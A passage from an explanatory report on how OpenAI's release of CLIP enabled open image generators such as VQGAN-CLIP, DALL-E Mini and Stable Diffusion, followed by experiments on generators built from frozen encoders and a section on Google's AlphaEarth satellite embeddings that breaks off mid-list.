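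In February, OpenAI published the autoencoder. Less than eight hours later, Murdock was posting pictures he had made by steering it with CLIP. The model card suggested training a transformer for it, but Murdock trained nothing. He used CLIP's score to choose the codes, although a search guided by that score is a poor replacement for a model that has learned which codes belong together.

VQGAN, which became the most popular generator to use with CLIP, was already public when CLIP was released. Researchers in Heidelberg had posted their VQGAN paper 19 days earlier, on 17 December 2020. Murdock and Katherine Crowson each began combining the two models in spring 2021, and Crowson's version has been public since April of that year. According to Crowson and colleagues, Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time but did not release it, and he later declined an offer to be a co-author.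 This overlap suggests that the method was fairly easy to find once both models were available.

Changing the generator changed the style. Pictures from The Big Sleep looked painted, while those from VQGAN looked more like sculpture. Outsiders could combine any newly published generator with CLIP in much the same way, so each release by someone other than OpenAI made CLIP more useful.

ML Berkeley judged the pictures less precise and lower in quality than those OpenAI had shown from DALL-E, and saw the work as an attempt by hackers to reproduce what DALL-E promised. It also valued the pictures' strangeness for its own sake.

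Some of CLIP's abilities took much longer to find. Months after the release, a member of a chat server run by EleutherAI, a research collective that works in public, noticed that adding "rendered in unreal engine" to a prompt made the pictures look much more realistic. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and CLIP's training data probably included many polished game images with that phrase in their captions. OpenAI had tested CLIP on more than 30 datasets before releasing it, but classification tests would not have revealed this.

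### From notebooks to commercial apps

Most people who developed VQGAN-CLIP further did so in notebooks, documents that combine text with code and can run on a remote computer through a web browser. Crowson and colleagues say this was because many users did not think of themselves as programmers and many had no suitable hardware. EleutherAI also ran a free bot on its chat server, with computing power from the cloud company CoreWeave. Many users stopped the program halfway, edited the unfinished picture by hand and let the program continue from there.

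By 2022, over a dozen commercial apps, including NightCafe and Wombo, offered the method as a service, and people had used it more than 10 million times on such sites. Artists had also sold over 500 of the pictures as NFTs, which are digital certificates of ownership. Researchers tried the method in materials design, and also adapted it to use sound instead of a text prompt. OpenAI benefited too, as its GLIDE team was among the groups that evaluated their own models by using them in place of VQGAN or CLIP.

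The method's developers reported these figures without explaining how they counted, or whether a "use" means a picture or a visit. But even a tenth of the reported number would show that companies had deployed CLIP widely while its model card placed all deployment out of scope. The card was only advisory, the licence allowed these deployments, and OpenAI had no technical means of stopping them once the companies had the weights.

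VQGAN-CLIP has 227 million weights in all, about one fiftieth of DALL-E's 12 billion. Much of its appeal was its low cost, since nobody had to train anything.

### Rebuilding DALL-E

Other outsiders wanted a generator that worked like DALL-E, with a transformer that predicts image codes from a caption. A programmer known as lucidrains wrote a public implementation of it, which had about 5,600 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. Anyone who wanted to train it still had to find the data and computing power.

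The Korean company Kakao Brain went further in 2021 with minDALL-E, a trained model with 1.3 billion weights, about a ninth as many as the original DALL-E. Judging by its title, the project used Conceptual Captions, a public collection of web pictures with cleaned-up captions. Crowson and colleagues estimate the training time at 504 hours on one V100, a graphics processor common at the time, plus 288 hours of further training on ImageNet. That adds up to 33 days on a single processor, and they put the price in the thousands of dollars. A small company or university group could therefore afford to build a smaller DALL-E within a year of the announcement.

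The most popular reproduction came from one person. Boris Dayma, an American machine learning consultant, built DALL-E Mini in summer 2021, about half a year after OpenAI announced DALL-E. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* explains how he did it:

1. Dayma took a published VQGAN and trained it further, so that it could turn pictures into codes and restore them.
2. He trained BART, a type of language model, to predict the VQGAN codes of a picture from its caption. He used 30 million captioned images from public datasets, without sexual or violent pictures.
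3. For a new caption, BART predicts several sets of codes, and VQGAN's decoder turns each into a picture.
4. CLIP ranks the pictures by how well they match the caption, and the user sees the best nine.

Dayma's system divided the work as DALL-E did, but with public models in two of the roles. VQGAN replaced the autoencoder, BART replaced the transformer, and OpenAI's own CLIP ranked the results. OpenAI had offered its autoencoder, but Dayma did not use it. His system depended on CLIP much less than VQGAN-CLIP did, because CLIP only sorted finished pictures, and without it users would have seen an unsorted selection.

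DALL-E Mini became widely popular only in June 2022, after Dayma had improved it. It was then making about 50,000 pictures a day, and he renamed it Craiyon. Outsiders were therefore about six months behind OpenAI with a first working version and 17 months behind with one that many people enjoyed using. By then they were behind again, because OpenAI had shown DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022.

### LAION's datasets and a second CLIP

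A better generator needed far more captioned pictures than Dayma had. LAION, a non-profit group of volunteers and academics, set out to collect them. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English text.

LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many pages attach a short text to each picture for people who cannot see it, and LAION's software collected the pictures with these texts. About 300 small rented computers downloaded the pictures, each handling 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links would take roughly four to six months.

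LAION then used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 version of CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each picture and its text, and discarded English pairs below 0.28. For other languages, it used a multilingual version of CLIP and a limit of 0.26. This removed around 90% of the original 50 billion images. LAION used the small ViT-B/32 throughout because OpenAI had not yet published the larger versions when the work began, so OpenAI's release schedule influenced which pictures ended up in the dataset.

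LAION also built its detectors for pornographic and otherwise offensive pictures on CLIP embeddings. It put a simple model on top of CLIP to predict how attractive people would find a picture, and used the predictions to choose 120 million pictures for a subset called LAION-Aesthetic.

Commercial laboratories also used the data. Google trained Imagen, a generator it did not release, partly on LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues warn that people should use LAION-5B in its current form only for academic research, but nobody could enforce this recommendation or the one in CLIP's model card.

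LAION's other aim was to train CLIP again from the beginning, with public data and code. The software for this is called OpenCLIP, and the group trained models with it on JUWELS Booster, a supercomputer in Germany. The usual test asks a model to sort ImageNet's pictures into 1,000 categories from the category names alone, with no training on ImageNet's labelled examples. The project page, *OpenCLIP*, gives these results:

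| Model | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million private pairs | 75.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 75.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 78.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 80.1% |

The copy was 2.7 points behind OpenAI's model when it used the same design and number of training pairs. Training on two billion pairs almost closed the gap, and larger models then passed OpenAI's. LAION reached parity on ViT-L/14 in 2022, between one and two years after OpenAI announced CLIP. LAION's *Reaching 80% zero-shot accuracy with OpenCLIP* reports that small changes to the test, such as different prompts or a slightly larger image, raise the last figure to 80.3% or 80.4%. A difference of 0.2 points between two ViT-L/14 models is therefore too small to mean much.

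OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs seem to have been better training data than LAION's 400 million, though differences between the training runs could explain some of the gap in performance. If OpenAI's data was better, the company withheld something valuable, and LAION made up for it by collecting more pairs.

### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion appeared in August 2022, 19 months after OpenAI announced DALL-E. Researchers in Munich developed it with the companies Stability AI and Runway, and anyone could download its weights.

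Schuhmann and colleagues report that the generator was trained on images from LAION's English pairs, its high-resolution subset and its aesthetic subset. LAION had filtered the pairs with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and used a CLIP-based model to choose attractive images for the aesthetic subset. LAION's *Large scale OpenCLIP* notes that the generator also uses a CLIP text encoder to process prompts.

The first version of Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. The encoder has 123 million weights, which OpenAI published only in January 2022. If OpenAI had withheld ViT-L/14 for another year, Stable Diffusion's developers would have had to use a smaller CLIP model or find another encoder.

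Katherine Crowson, who started VQGAN-CLIP, also co-wrote the LAION-5B paper, which lists her as a member of LAION, Stability AI and EleutherAI.

### Did releasing CLIP lead to open image generators?

CLIP's release almost certainly made the first wave of pictures possible. BigGAN was public well before January 2021, but hobbyists began using it to draw from free text only after CLIP appeared, and they did so within weeks, with the generator unchanged. OpenAI announced DALL-E on the same day, which may have given people the idea, but only CLIP gave them a way to make BigGAN follow a sentence.

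Stable Diffusion's developers used CLIP to encode prompts and trained the system on data selected with CLIP, so it would not exist in that form without OpenAI's release. They could not have taken a similar encoder from another company. Schuhmann and colleagues point out that later papers on comparable models came without the models or the training data. Google, for example, trained ALIGN on 1.8 billion image-text pairs that it did not release.

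But a useful part may still be replaceable. By November 2022, outsiders no longer needed OpenAI's weights to encode prompts. That month, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, three months after the first version, with a text encoder from OpenCLIP instead of OpenAI's.

OpenCLIP shows that outsiders could repeat CLIP's training, but not that they could have done so if CLIP had never been public, because LAION trained it on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had selected. ALIGN is some evidence that they could have. Google's researchers trained it on data they had filtered only with simple frequency-based rules, and it had similar abilities to CLIP. OpenAI also built its own dataset from search terms, with no earlier CLIP to clean it. A group as determined as LAION could probably have trained a usable encoder without CLIP, with more data and at greater cost.

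Image generation from text predates DALL-E. OpenAI's DALL-E announcement traces the approach to work by Reed and colleagues in 2016, who trained a GAN on text embeddings from an encoder "not unlike CLIP". Other laboratories were also building text-to-image transformers in 2021, including CogView and several related systems listed in the *‘DALL·E 1’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website. In VentureBeat's *Two years after DALL-E debut, its inventor is surprised by impact*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, dates the wave of research from DALL-E, the model OpenAI withheld. She attributes the wave to fundamental advances in language and image processing, and calls diffusion a breakthrough that most people in the area had not seen coming.

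That dating is reasonable. OpenAI showed DALL-E's pictures and described its design, which told everyone that the problem was solvable and roughly how to solve it. Dayma and Kakao Brain worked from that information, which shows that a laboratory can help others build a model even while withholding its own model's weights.

If OpenAI had withheld CLIP, most of the hobbyist pictures of 2021 would probably not have existed. Open generators as good as Stable Diffusion would probably still have come, perhaps a year or two later. This estimate is based mainly on how long LAION took to match ViT-L/14. LAION used CLIP to help prepare its data, so the delay could have been longer.

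OpenAI made CLIP's weights, CLIP's paper and DALL-E's pictures public within weeks of each other, so their effects cannot be separated from this one case. It is also unknown what would have happened if OpenAI had published DALL-E too. Outsiders might have fine-tuned it and paid little attention to CLIP. The case is famous because outsiders built so much with CLIP, and an encoder they ignored would have left no such history. When CLIP was released, several good generators were already public and lacked only a way to follow text. A laboratory that publishes an encoder in a field with no public generators may not get similar results.

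### CLIP's present role

People and programs still download OpenAI's CLIP millions of times a month. OpenAI's Hugging Face page for ViT-B/32 showed 23.7 million downloads in a month in July 2026. For ViT-L/14, a Hugging Face listing from April gives 28.8 million, apparently also for one month, but OpenAI's page showed 6.4 million in August. Such a large change in four months probably reflects automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of the number of users.

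Comparisons within the April listing are safer. In it, LAION's ViT-H/14 has 398,000 downloads, about one seventieth as many as OpenAI's ViT-L/14, even though LAION's model is more accurate on ImageNet. OpenAI's model probably remains in use partly because it is less than half the size and because software written for the first Stable Diffusion needs its text encoder.

Newer image generators rely less on CLIP. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the first FLUX models, all from 2024, combine CLIP text encoders with T5, a Google language model that learned from text alone. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, from August 2025, takes its text vectors from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both text and pictures, instead of CLIP. In November 2025, the German company Black Forest Labs also dropped CLIP from FLUX.2. Like Stable Diffusion, FLUX.2 uses an encoder that another company had published, a model from Mistral AI.

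## Experiments on generators built from published encoders

Better generators, data and hardware arrived at the same time as CLIP, so its history cannot show how much the encoder contributed. Controlled experiments can separate these contributions. The experiments of 2021 and 2022 use CLIP to steer or instruct a generator. Those since 2024 use newer encoders to reduce the training a generator needs, by reported factors of 4 to 47.

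### VQGAN-CLIP and its rivals

Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched their prompts. The instructions put a poor picture that fitted its prompt above a good picture that did not. Averaged over 12 prompts, the ratings were:

| System | Mean rating | Picture shown to raters |
|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP | 4.6 | First result |
| GLIDE (filtered) with CLIP guidance | 3.3 | Best of five |
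| minDALL-E | 2.7 | Best of five |
| GLIDE (filtered) without CLIP | 2.3 | Best of five |

VQGAN-CLIP had the highest rating on 11 of the 12 prompts, even though Crowson and colleagues gave each rival five attempts. They do not state how many people rated the images, but the scores suggest six. All 48 ratings end in 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8, the only final digits that an average of six whole numbers can have when rounded to one decimal place.

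There were only six raters, but a lead of 1.3 points on a five-point scale is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. The team wrote them from its experience with these models, without knowing how each model would do on them. Several specify an artistic style, such as a charcoal drawing of a cathedral. VQGAN-CLIP's developers cared about style rather than the photographic realism that GLIDE's developers wanted. Prompts for ordinary photographs might have produced a different ranking.

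The test also provides little evidence about the models OpenAI withheld, because the team could test only minDALL-E, from Kakao Brain, and GLIDE (filtered), a small version of GLIDE that OpenAI trained on pictures without people for public release.

### What each picture cost

Because CLIP guidance searches afresh for every picture, a trained generator becomes cheaper if people use it enough. On a V100 graphics processor, VQGAN-CLIP took 188.3 seconds per picture and minDALL-E took 16.3. Training minDALL-E took 792 hours on a V100. The two cost the same after n pictures, where

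188.3 × n = 792 × 3,600 + 16.3 × n

This gives n = 2,851,200 / 172.0, or about 16,600 pictures. Crowson and colleagues give about 15,800. GLIDE (filtered) is faster, at 9.7 seconds per picture, but its training took the equivalent of 19,200 V100-hours. The same calculation for GLIDE gives 387,000 pictures, compared with their figure of 384,000.

CLIP guidance took far less computing than training a model for an artist who wanted a few hundred pictures, but more for its users as a group. If each of the 10 million uses on commercial sites produced one full picture on a V100, together they took about 520,000 hours of computing. MinDALL-E would have needed about 46,000 hours, including its training, though raters' scores suggest its pictures would have been worse.

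The calculation leaves out the training of CLIP and VQGAN because other people had already trained them. minDALL-E was also already trained for anyone who downloaded its weights, so the break-even point matters mainly to someone deciding whether to train a new generator.

### CLIP guidance against classifier-free guidance

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance as ways to make the same generator follow a caption more closely. The generator had 3.5 billion weights and already took captions as input. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the caption, so it needs no second model.

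The team first used human judges to find the best strength for each kind of guidance. It then collected 1,000 comparisons between pairs of pictures for realism and another 1,000 for how well they matched the caption. From these it computed Elo scores, the rating system of competitive chess:

| Method | Match to caption | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
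| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |

A method that scores d points higher than another should win a comparison between them with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Classifier-free guidance scores 155.9 points higher than CLIP guidance for photorealism, which implies that it wins 71% of the time, and 81.6 points higher for captions, which implies 62%. CLIP guidance helps with captions, where it should beat no guidance 69% of the time, but for photorealism it should win only 52% of the time.

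Crowson and colleagues tested only a small GLIDE, and the full model may have done better. OpenAI compared its full model with a 300-million-weight model, which was the same size as the released one but trained on unfiltered data. The resulting Elo scores imply that people prefer the full model 65% of the time for photorealism and 60% of the time for how well images match their captions.

The two guidance methods ranked the other way on CLIP score, the average similarity CLIP finds between pictures and their captions. CLIP guidance raised this score much more than classifier-free guidance did for the same loss of picture quality. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples, pictures that score well because of CLIP's mistakes, and ran the human comparison to check.

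The reason is general. Write a picture's score as

s(x) = m(x) + e(x)

where m is how well the picture really matches and e is the scorer's error. Among pictures that nobody chose for their score, the errors roughly cancel out, and a higher average s means a better match. A search for high s favours pictures with a large m, but also pictures with a large e. Suppose that m and e are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 512 pictures will then have a score about 4.3 above the average, but only half of that, 2.15, comes from a better match. The selected picture is better than average, but its score exaggerates how much better.

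Guiding a generator with an encoder's gradient is riskier than using the encoder to rank finished pictures. Ranking only chooses among pictures the generator would have made anyway, while a gradient can create new ones in which the encoder's error is larger than in any ordinary picture. OpenAI's comparison of GLIDE with DALL-E suggests that ranking helped DALL-E match captions. People preferred GLIDE's match to the caption 80% of the time when DALL-E's pictures were unranked, and 69% of the time when CLIP ranked them. Ranking did not make DALL-E's pictures look more realistic, as GLIDE's share on photorealism went from 84% to 87%.

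Scoring a generator with a different CLIP from the one that guided it does not make the score reliable. Nichol and colleagues guided a generator with a CLIP they had trained on noisy images and scored the results with the published ViT-B/16 CLIP. The score was still misleading, probably because models with similar training make similar mistakes.

Outsiders were also handicapped because OpenAI had not trained the published CLIP on the noisy, half-finished pictures that a diffusion model produces along the way. Programs built on it needed random crops and extra loss terms to get recognisable results. With OpenAI's noise-trained CLIP, the pictures were as good or better without either. This comparison is based on inspecting sample pictures, not on a count of votes.

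These results come from a generator trained on captions at large scale. GLIDE (filtered) had less of this training, and Crowson and colleagues' raters scored it a full point higher with CLIP than without. A published encoder probably helps most when the generator has had little training on text, as was the case with BigGAN in 2021.

### Testing a release together with what is already public

Before releasing GLIDE (filtered), OpenAI tried to limit what people could do with it by removing pictures of people, many violent pictures and two hate symbols from the training data. The filters relied on CLIP. To find pictures of people, for example, the team put a simple classifier on top of CLIP's embeddings and adjusted it to miss fewer than 1% of them. The classifier missed none in a check of 1,024 pictures.

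OpenAI then had testers try to get harmful pictures from the model alone, and they never obtained a recognisable human. It next ran the model in Katherine Crowson's public program for CLIP guidance, using a CLIP trained on unfiltered data. The combination produced some recognisable facial expressions and some hateful imagery.

The first stage could not have revealed this. A filter makes faces rare in a generator's output, but it may not remove every set of shapes that resembles one. Suppose one in a million of the generator's pictures looks like a face, and CLIP's score makes such pictures 100,000 times more likely for the prompt "a happy person". One picture in ten would then look like a face. Neither model's behaviour alone predicts what the pair will do, because the filtered generator produces the shapes and CLIP identifies which of them look like faces.

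As a control, OpenAI also ran the same program and the same CLIP with a diffusion model that was already public, trained on ImageNet. That model's pictures were about as good and often more recognisable. Anyone could already make such pictures, so the new release seemed to add little.

The team applied the same test to a second release, a CLIP model it had trained on noised images from a filtered dataset. It paired this model with GLIDE (filtered) and with a public ImageNet model. For the prompts the team tried, these pairings produced violent images and images of people that were not much better than what the public CLIP models already made possible.

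The design was good, but OpenAI reported impressions and example pictures instead of counts, and its own staff chose the prompts. The team also did not determine how people might use the model's ability to fill in part of an existing photo. The result holds only for the models that were public in late 2021. Someone may later publish a partner model that makes the combination much more capable, and by then it will be too late to withdraw the weights.

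### Three ways to give a generator CLIP's embedding

Ramesh and colleagues tested whether a generator built on CLIP needs a prior. They trained a small decoder that takes CLIP text embeddings directly and a small unCLIP system, which has a prior and a decoder that takes image embeddings. They also gave text embeddings to the unCLIP decoder, which had not been trained on them.

They measured the results with Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image classifier called Inception turns thousands of real and generated pictures into vectors, and FID measures how far apart the two groups are, so lower is better. If each vector were a single number, FID would be (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ₁ and μ₂ are the groups' averages and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations.

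| What the decoder receives | Did it train on such input? | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Image embedding from the prior | Yes | 7.99 |
| Text embedding | Yes | 9.16 |
| Text embedding | No | 16.55 |

Most of the loss in quality comes from giving a decoder a type of embedding it wasn't trained on. A decoder trained on text embeddings performs nearly as well as a system with a prior, so an outsider can skip the prior. People preferred the system with a prior to this decoder 57.0% of the time for photorealism and 53.1% of the time for how well images matched their captions. Both figures have a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, so the caption result could be a tie.

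The full-size unCLIP had a decoder with the same design as GLIDE's generator, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the embedding adds. People found unCLIP's pictures more varied than GLIDE's 70.5% of the time, but preferred them for photorealism only 48.9% of the time and for matching the caption 45.3% of the time. Passing the caption through a CLIP image embedding therefore made the pictures more varied but somewhat less accurate. An outsider using the public versions of CLIP, which were weaker than the one in these experiments, might have seen different results.

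### Teaching a generator with a frozen encoder

A generator has to learn what pictures contain as well as how to draw them. A published encoder has already learned the first part. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, gave this knowledge to a diffusion model while it trained. Their method, REPA, adds a second term to the usual loss:

L = L_denoise − λ × (average over patches of cos(yₙ, h(gₙ)))

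Here yₙ is the frozen encoder's vector for patch n of the clean picture, gₙ is the generator's internal vector for the same patch of the noisy picture, and h is a small trained network that converts one kind of vector into the other. The weight λ was usually 0.5. The second term trains the generator to predict the encoder's vector for a clean patch from the noisy version. The team applied it only to the output of the eighth layer so that the later layers could model fine detail.

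The REPA experiments used ImageNet and a generator with 675 million weights. Without guidance, the plain generator reached an FID of 8.3 after 7 million training steps, while the generator trained with REPA reached 7.9 after 400,000, which is 17.5 times fewer. With classifier-free guidance, which most users would turn on, the plain generator scored 2.06 after 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), and the REPA generator scored 1.96 after 200, one-seventh as many.

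The team also ran tests that changed only the encoder. A smaller generator had an FID of 18.8 without REPA, 11.0 with CLIP as the teacher and 9.7 with DINOv2, which was trained only on images. CLIP helped, but training on captions was evidently not what mattered most here.

### Generating in the encoder's own vectors

Zheng and colleagues used the encoder more directly. Their generator produces DINOv2 patch vectors, and a decoder they trained turns these into a picture. They call the frozen encoder and the decoder together a representation autoencoder (RAE). It replaces the variational autoencoder (VAE), which most image generators use and which learns only to compress pictures and restore them.

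At first this made things worse. Even with layers wide enough for the patch vectors, a standard generator scored an FID of 23.08 after 80 epochs, against 7.13 with a VAE. The main cause was the amount of noise in training. Many of the 196,608 numbers for each picture carry overlapping information, so noise that would hide a small VAE code leaves much of the picture readable. The remedy changes each noise level t, from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise, into

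t′ = αt / (1 + (α − 1)t), with α = √(196,608 / 4,096) = 6.93

A level of 0.5 becomes 0.87, so the generator trains much more on heavily obscured pictures. This change alone reduced the FID to 4.81. Adding slight noise to the vectors while training the decoder lowered it to 4.28, and giving the generator a wide final section lowered it to 2.16.

Two controls help to explain the gain. When the same generator worked on raw pixels, also with 768 numbers per patch, its FID was 30.56, so having many numbers isn't an advantage in itself, and the way the encoder organises them must matter. With a VAE, the wide final section worsened the FID from 7.13 to 11.70, so the improved generator can't explain the gain either.

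Zheng and colleagues report that their method, before they added the wide section, trained 47 times faster than the plain generator and 16 times faster than REPA. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* then combined the two approaches, using one frozen encoder both for the vectors and as REPA's teacher. It also summed the outputs of several encoder layers to recover detail. The number of epochs needed to reach an FID of 2 without guidance fell from 177 to 35. The paper's headline claim of more than tenfold faster training is instead based on comparing 80 epochs with the 800 that the original method needed for its best result.

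FID has the same weakness as CLIP's score because it also depends on a single network. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* therefore measured the distance with six networks. The original RAE, which generates DINOv2 vectors, scored better than REPA-E, an improved version of REPA, when the distance was measured with DINOv2 (2.11 against 2.44, where lower is better), but worse when it was measured with CLIP (7.87 against 6.28). The newer version of RAE, which uses DINOv3, beat both earlier methods on five of the six networks, which is stronger evidence than a record FID.

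### Frozen or adjusted encoders

A frozen encoder loses some fine detail, and researchers disagree about whether to adjust it. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) reports that training an encoder further to reconstruct pictures makes its vectors harder to generate, because they then vary along far fewer independent directions. To address this, it has the generator predict the clean vectors instead of the direction from noise to picture. *DecQ* (2026) leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a few extra vectors to collect detail from its middle layers, which improved both reconstructed and generated pictures. *SPAE* (2026) argues that such large vectors are poorly suited to generation in any case, and compresses them first.

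All of these methods need the encoder's weights, and two of them also need its internal layers. None of them would work if a company offered the encoder only through an online service that returned one embedding per picture.

### Does the saving hold at scale?

ImageNet is an easy case, with about a million tidy pictures in 1,000 categories. It also favors DINOv2, whose training relied heavily on ImageNet. Tong, Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026). They trained generators of 0.5 to 9.8 billion weights to produce pictures from captions. The generators worked either in the vectors of SigLIP 2, a frozen encoder from Google, or in those of the VAE from FLUX, a leading image generator. The only other difference was a small one in picture size.

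With a generator of 2.4 billion weights, the encoder version learned 4.0 times faster on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the objects, numbers and colours in the prompt, and 4.6 times faster on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. The encoder version stayed ahead at every generator size, although the benefit of a bigger generator levelled off above about 6 billion weights.

| Comparison | Task | Reported saving in training |
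|---|---|---|
| REPA against a plain generator | ImageNet | 17.5 times |
| RAE against a plain generator | ImageNet | 47 times |
| RAE against REPA | ImageNet | 16 times |
| RAE against FLUX's VAE | Pictures from captions | 4.0 to 4.6 times |

The saving in the last row is smaller partly because the comparison is with FLUX's VAE, which is much better than the one in the ImageNet tests. A fourfold saving would still be very useful to anyone training a large generator.

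This early lead may not last through a full training run, however. The runs that compared different sizes had 30,000 steps of 2,048 pictures each, or 61 million pictures. That is about one pass through the 64-million-picture training set, far less than a commercial generator gets. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, the newer RAE led FLUX's VAE on GenEval by 62.4 to 41.7 after the main training, but by only 82.7 to 78.3 after further training on a small set of high-quality pictures.

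Tong and colleagues found a different advantage at that later stage. Generators using the VAE began to memorise the small set and got much worse after 64 passes through it, while those using the encoder declined only slightly after 256. However, FLUX's VAE reconstructs pictures more accurately, especially those containing writing. On pictures of text, its error (FID) was 0.64, compared with 1.62 for the SigLIP 2 version.

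The main evidence against relying on published encoders comes from Black Forest Labs, the company that makes FLUX. In *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis*, Chefer, Esser and colleagues (2026) repeated REPA with a series of stronger encoders and found that the pictures got worse. The smallest encoder, DINOv2-B, gave the best FID, and the most capable, DINOv3-H+, gave the worst. For both video and audio, most of the encoders they tried gave worse results than using no encoder, including two that had seemed well suited to video.

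Their alternative, Self-Flow, adds more noise to some patches of a training picture than to others, and trains the generator to predict the internal vectors that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from a cleaner version. In generating pictures from captions, it learned about 2.8 times faster than REPA and kept improving after REPA levelled off. However, each step requires a second pass through the network, which offsets some of that speedup. The final FID was modestly better, at 3.61 against 3.92 for REPA.

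These results are stronger evidence against REPA than against RAE. On ImageNet, Self-Flow reached an FID of 5.70 after 4 million steps. In Chefer and colleagues' own test, an RAE reached 3.24 after 1 million steps, and adding Self-Flow to it improved the FID to 2.95. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* may also explain why stronger encoders can make REPA worse. Across 27 encoders, REPA's results depended mainly on how well the encoder captures a picture's layout. RAE's results depended on how well the encoder recognises what the picture shows, and developers usually call an encoder stronger when it is better at this recognition.

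Nobody in this debate is neutral. Saining Xie of New York University co-wrote the REPA paper, both main RAE papers and *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, while Black Forest Labs sells generators. The savings figures also exclude the cost of training the encoder, which its publisher has already paid. Outsiders avoid that cost, so a company that publishes only an encoder still makes it cheaper for others to train generators. I estimate from these numbers that the saving for a large text-to-image generator is closer to 4 times than to 47 times, and lower still if training continues until both versions stop improving.

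## Satellite embeddings published without their model

AlphaEarth users have only the vectors that Google has already computed and can't run the model on new images, as researchers who build image generators on a published encoder can. They can use those vectors to map crops, forests or land cover from a few hundred labelled points. By October 2026, open rivals had beaten AlphaEarth's vectors on most tests comparing them.

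### How AlphaEarth condenses a year

AlphaEarth's encoder uses images from three satellite programmes. Sentinel-2 takes pictures in visible and infrared light, Landsat 8 and 9 also measure heat, and Sentinel-1 uses radar, which passes through cloud. The encoder receives a sequence of these images with the exact time of each. It compares distant parts of the scene, compares dates and processes fine local detail, all at the same time. It then produces one vector of 64 numbers, with a length of 1, for every 10-metre square.

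Brown and colleagues trained the model on more than 3 billion observations, from sites that cover about 1.1% of the land surface. Training combines four objectives:

1. A decoder receives the vector with some random noise, a date and details of a sensor, and predicts what that sensor measured there.
2. The program computes dot products between the vectors of different places and pushes them towards zero, which spreads the vectors out.
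3. A "teacher" and a "student" version of the encoder learn to give matching vectors for the same place.
4. A text model embeds Wikipedia articles about places and records of plant and animal sightings, and training aligns each text's embedding with the vector of its location.

The decoder also has to predict measurements that the encoder never receives, including elevation, rainfall, temperature, a US map of land cover, and tree heights measured by a laser on the International Space Station. The encoder therefore has to learn which patterns in ordinary images go with tall trees or dry summers, so a vector can contain information about tree height in a place the laser never measured. During training, the decoder's average error for the laser's height measurements was about 3.85 metres.

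Spreading the vectors out makes similarities easier to interpret. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a cosine similarity of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125. If the vectors were spread perfectly evenly, two unrelated places would almost never have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is four standard deviations above the average.

The team trained one version with about a billion weights and another with about 480 million, and chose the smaller one because it takes less computing power to run.

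### What Google released and what it kept

Each of the 64 numbers takes up one byte. With 1.4 trillion vectors, a year takes up

1.4 × 10¹² × 64 bytes ≈ 9 × 10¹³ bytes

or about 90 terabytes. The nine years from 2017 to 2025 come to about 800 terabytes, but few users need all of that. A district of 10 by 10 kilometres contains a million squares, and its vectors for one year take up 64 megabytes.

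The encoder originally produces four bytes per number. Google reduced this to one and reports a negligible effect on accuracy. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Foundations Embeddings for Wildfire Susceptibility Mapping* (2026) gives the formula for turning a stored whole number q, between −128 and 127, back into an entry e of the vector:

e = sign(q) × (q / 127.5)²

A stored 45 becomes 0.125 and a stored 46 becomes 0.130. Near the top of the range the steps are almost three times as wide, with 126 becoming 0.977 and 127 becoming 0.992. The formula is most precise for small values, which suits these vectors because each has 64 entries and a length of 1, so most entries are small.

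In November 2025 Google replaced the 2017 layer with one that used more radar images. By March 2026 it had added a layer for 2025, according to the Google Maps Platform newsletter *Edição 20 • Março de 2026* (2026). The vectors are on Google Earth Engine, an online service for analysing maps, and in a public cloud storage folder, where Google now pays the download fees. The company promises further annual layers and at least a year's notice of any change in delivery, as long as the US and European agencies keep supplying images. It has also published the paper's test data and training site locations.

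Google has still not released the encoder's code or weights, but it has begun to run the model on request. In summer 2026, Google Maps Platform's *Introducing Custom Satellite Embeddings, powered by AlphaEarth Foundations* announced a service that provides vectors for areas and periods the customer chooses, at intervals as short as five days. The service is in private preview for organisations, and Google invited academics to apply for a free sample dataset. Outsiders can now get vectors for periods other than calendar years, but only if Google agrees to compute them. The service also gives Google a commercial reason to withhold the encoder, although the announcement does not connect the two.

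### From labelled points to a map

Suppose a researcher wants to map the maize in a district in 2024:

1. The researcher records the positions of 100 points in maize fields and 100 points elsewhere.
2. A short program looks up the 2024 vector at each point, which gives a table of 200 rows and 64 columns.
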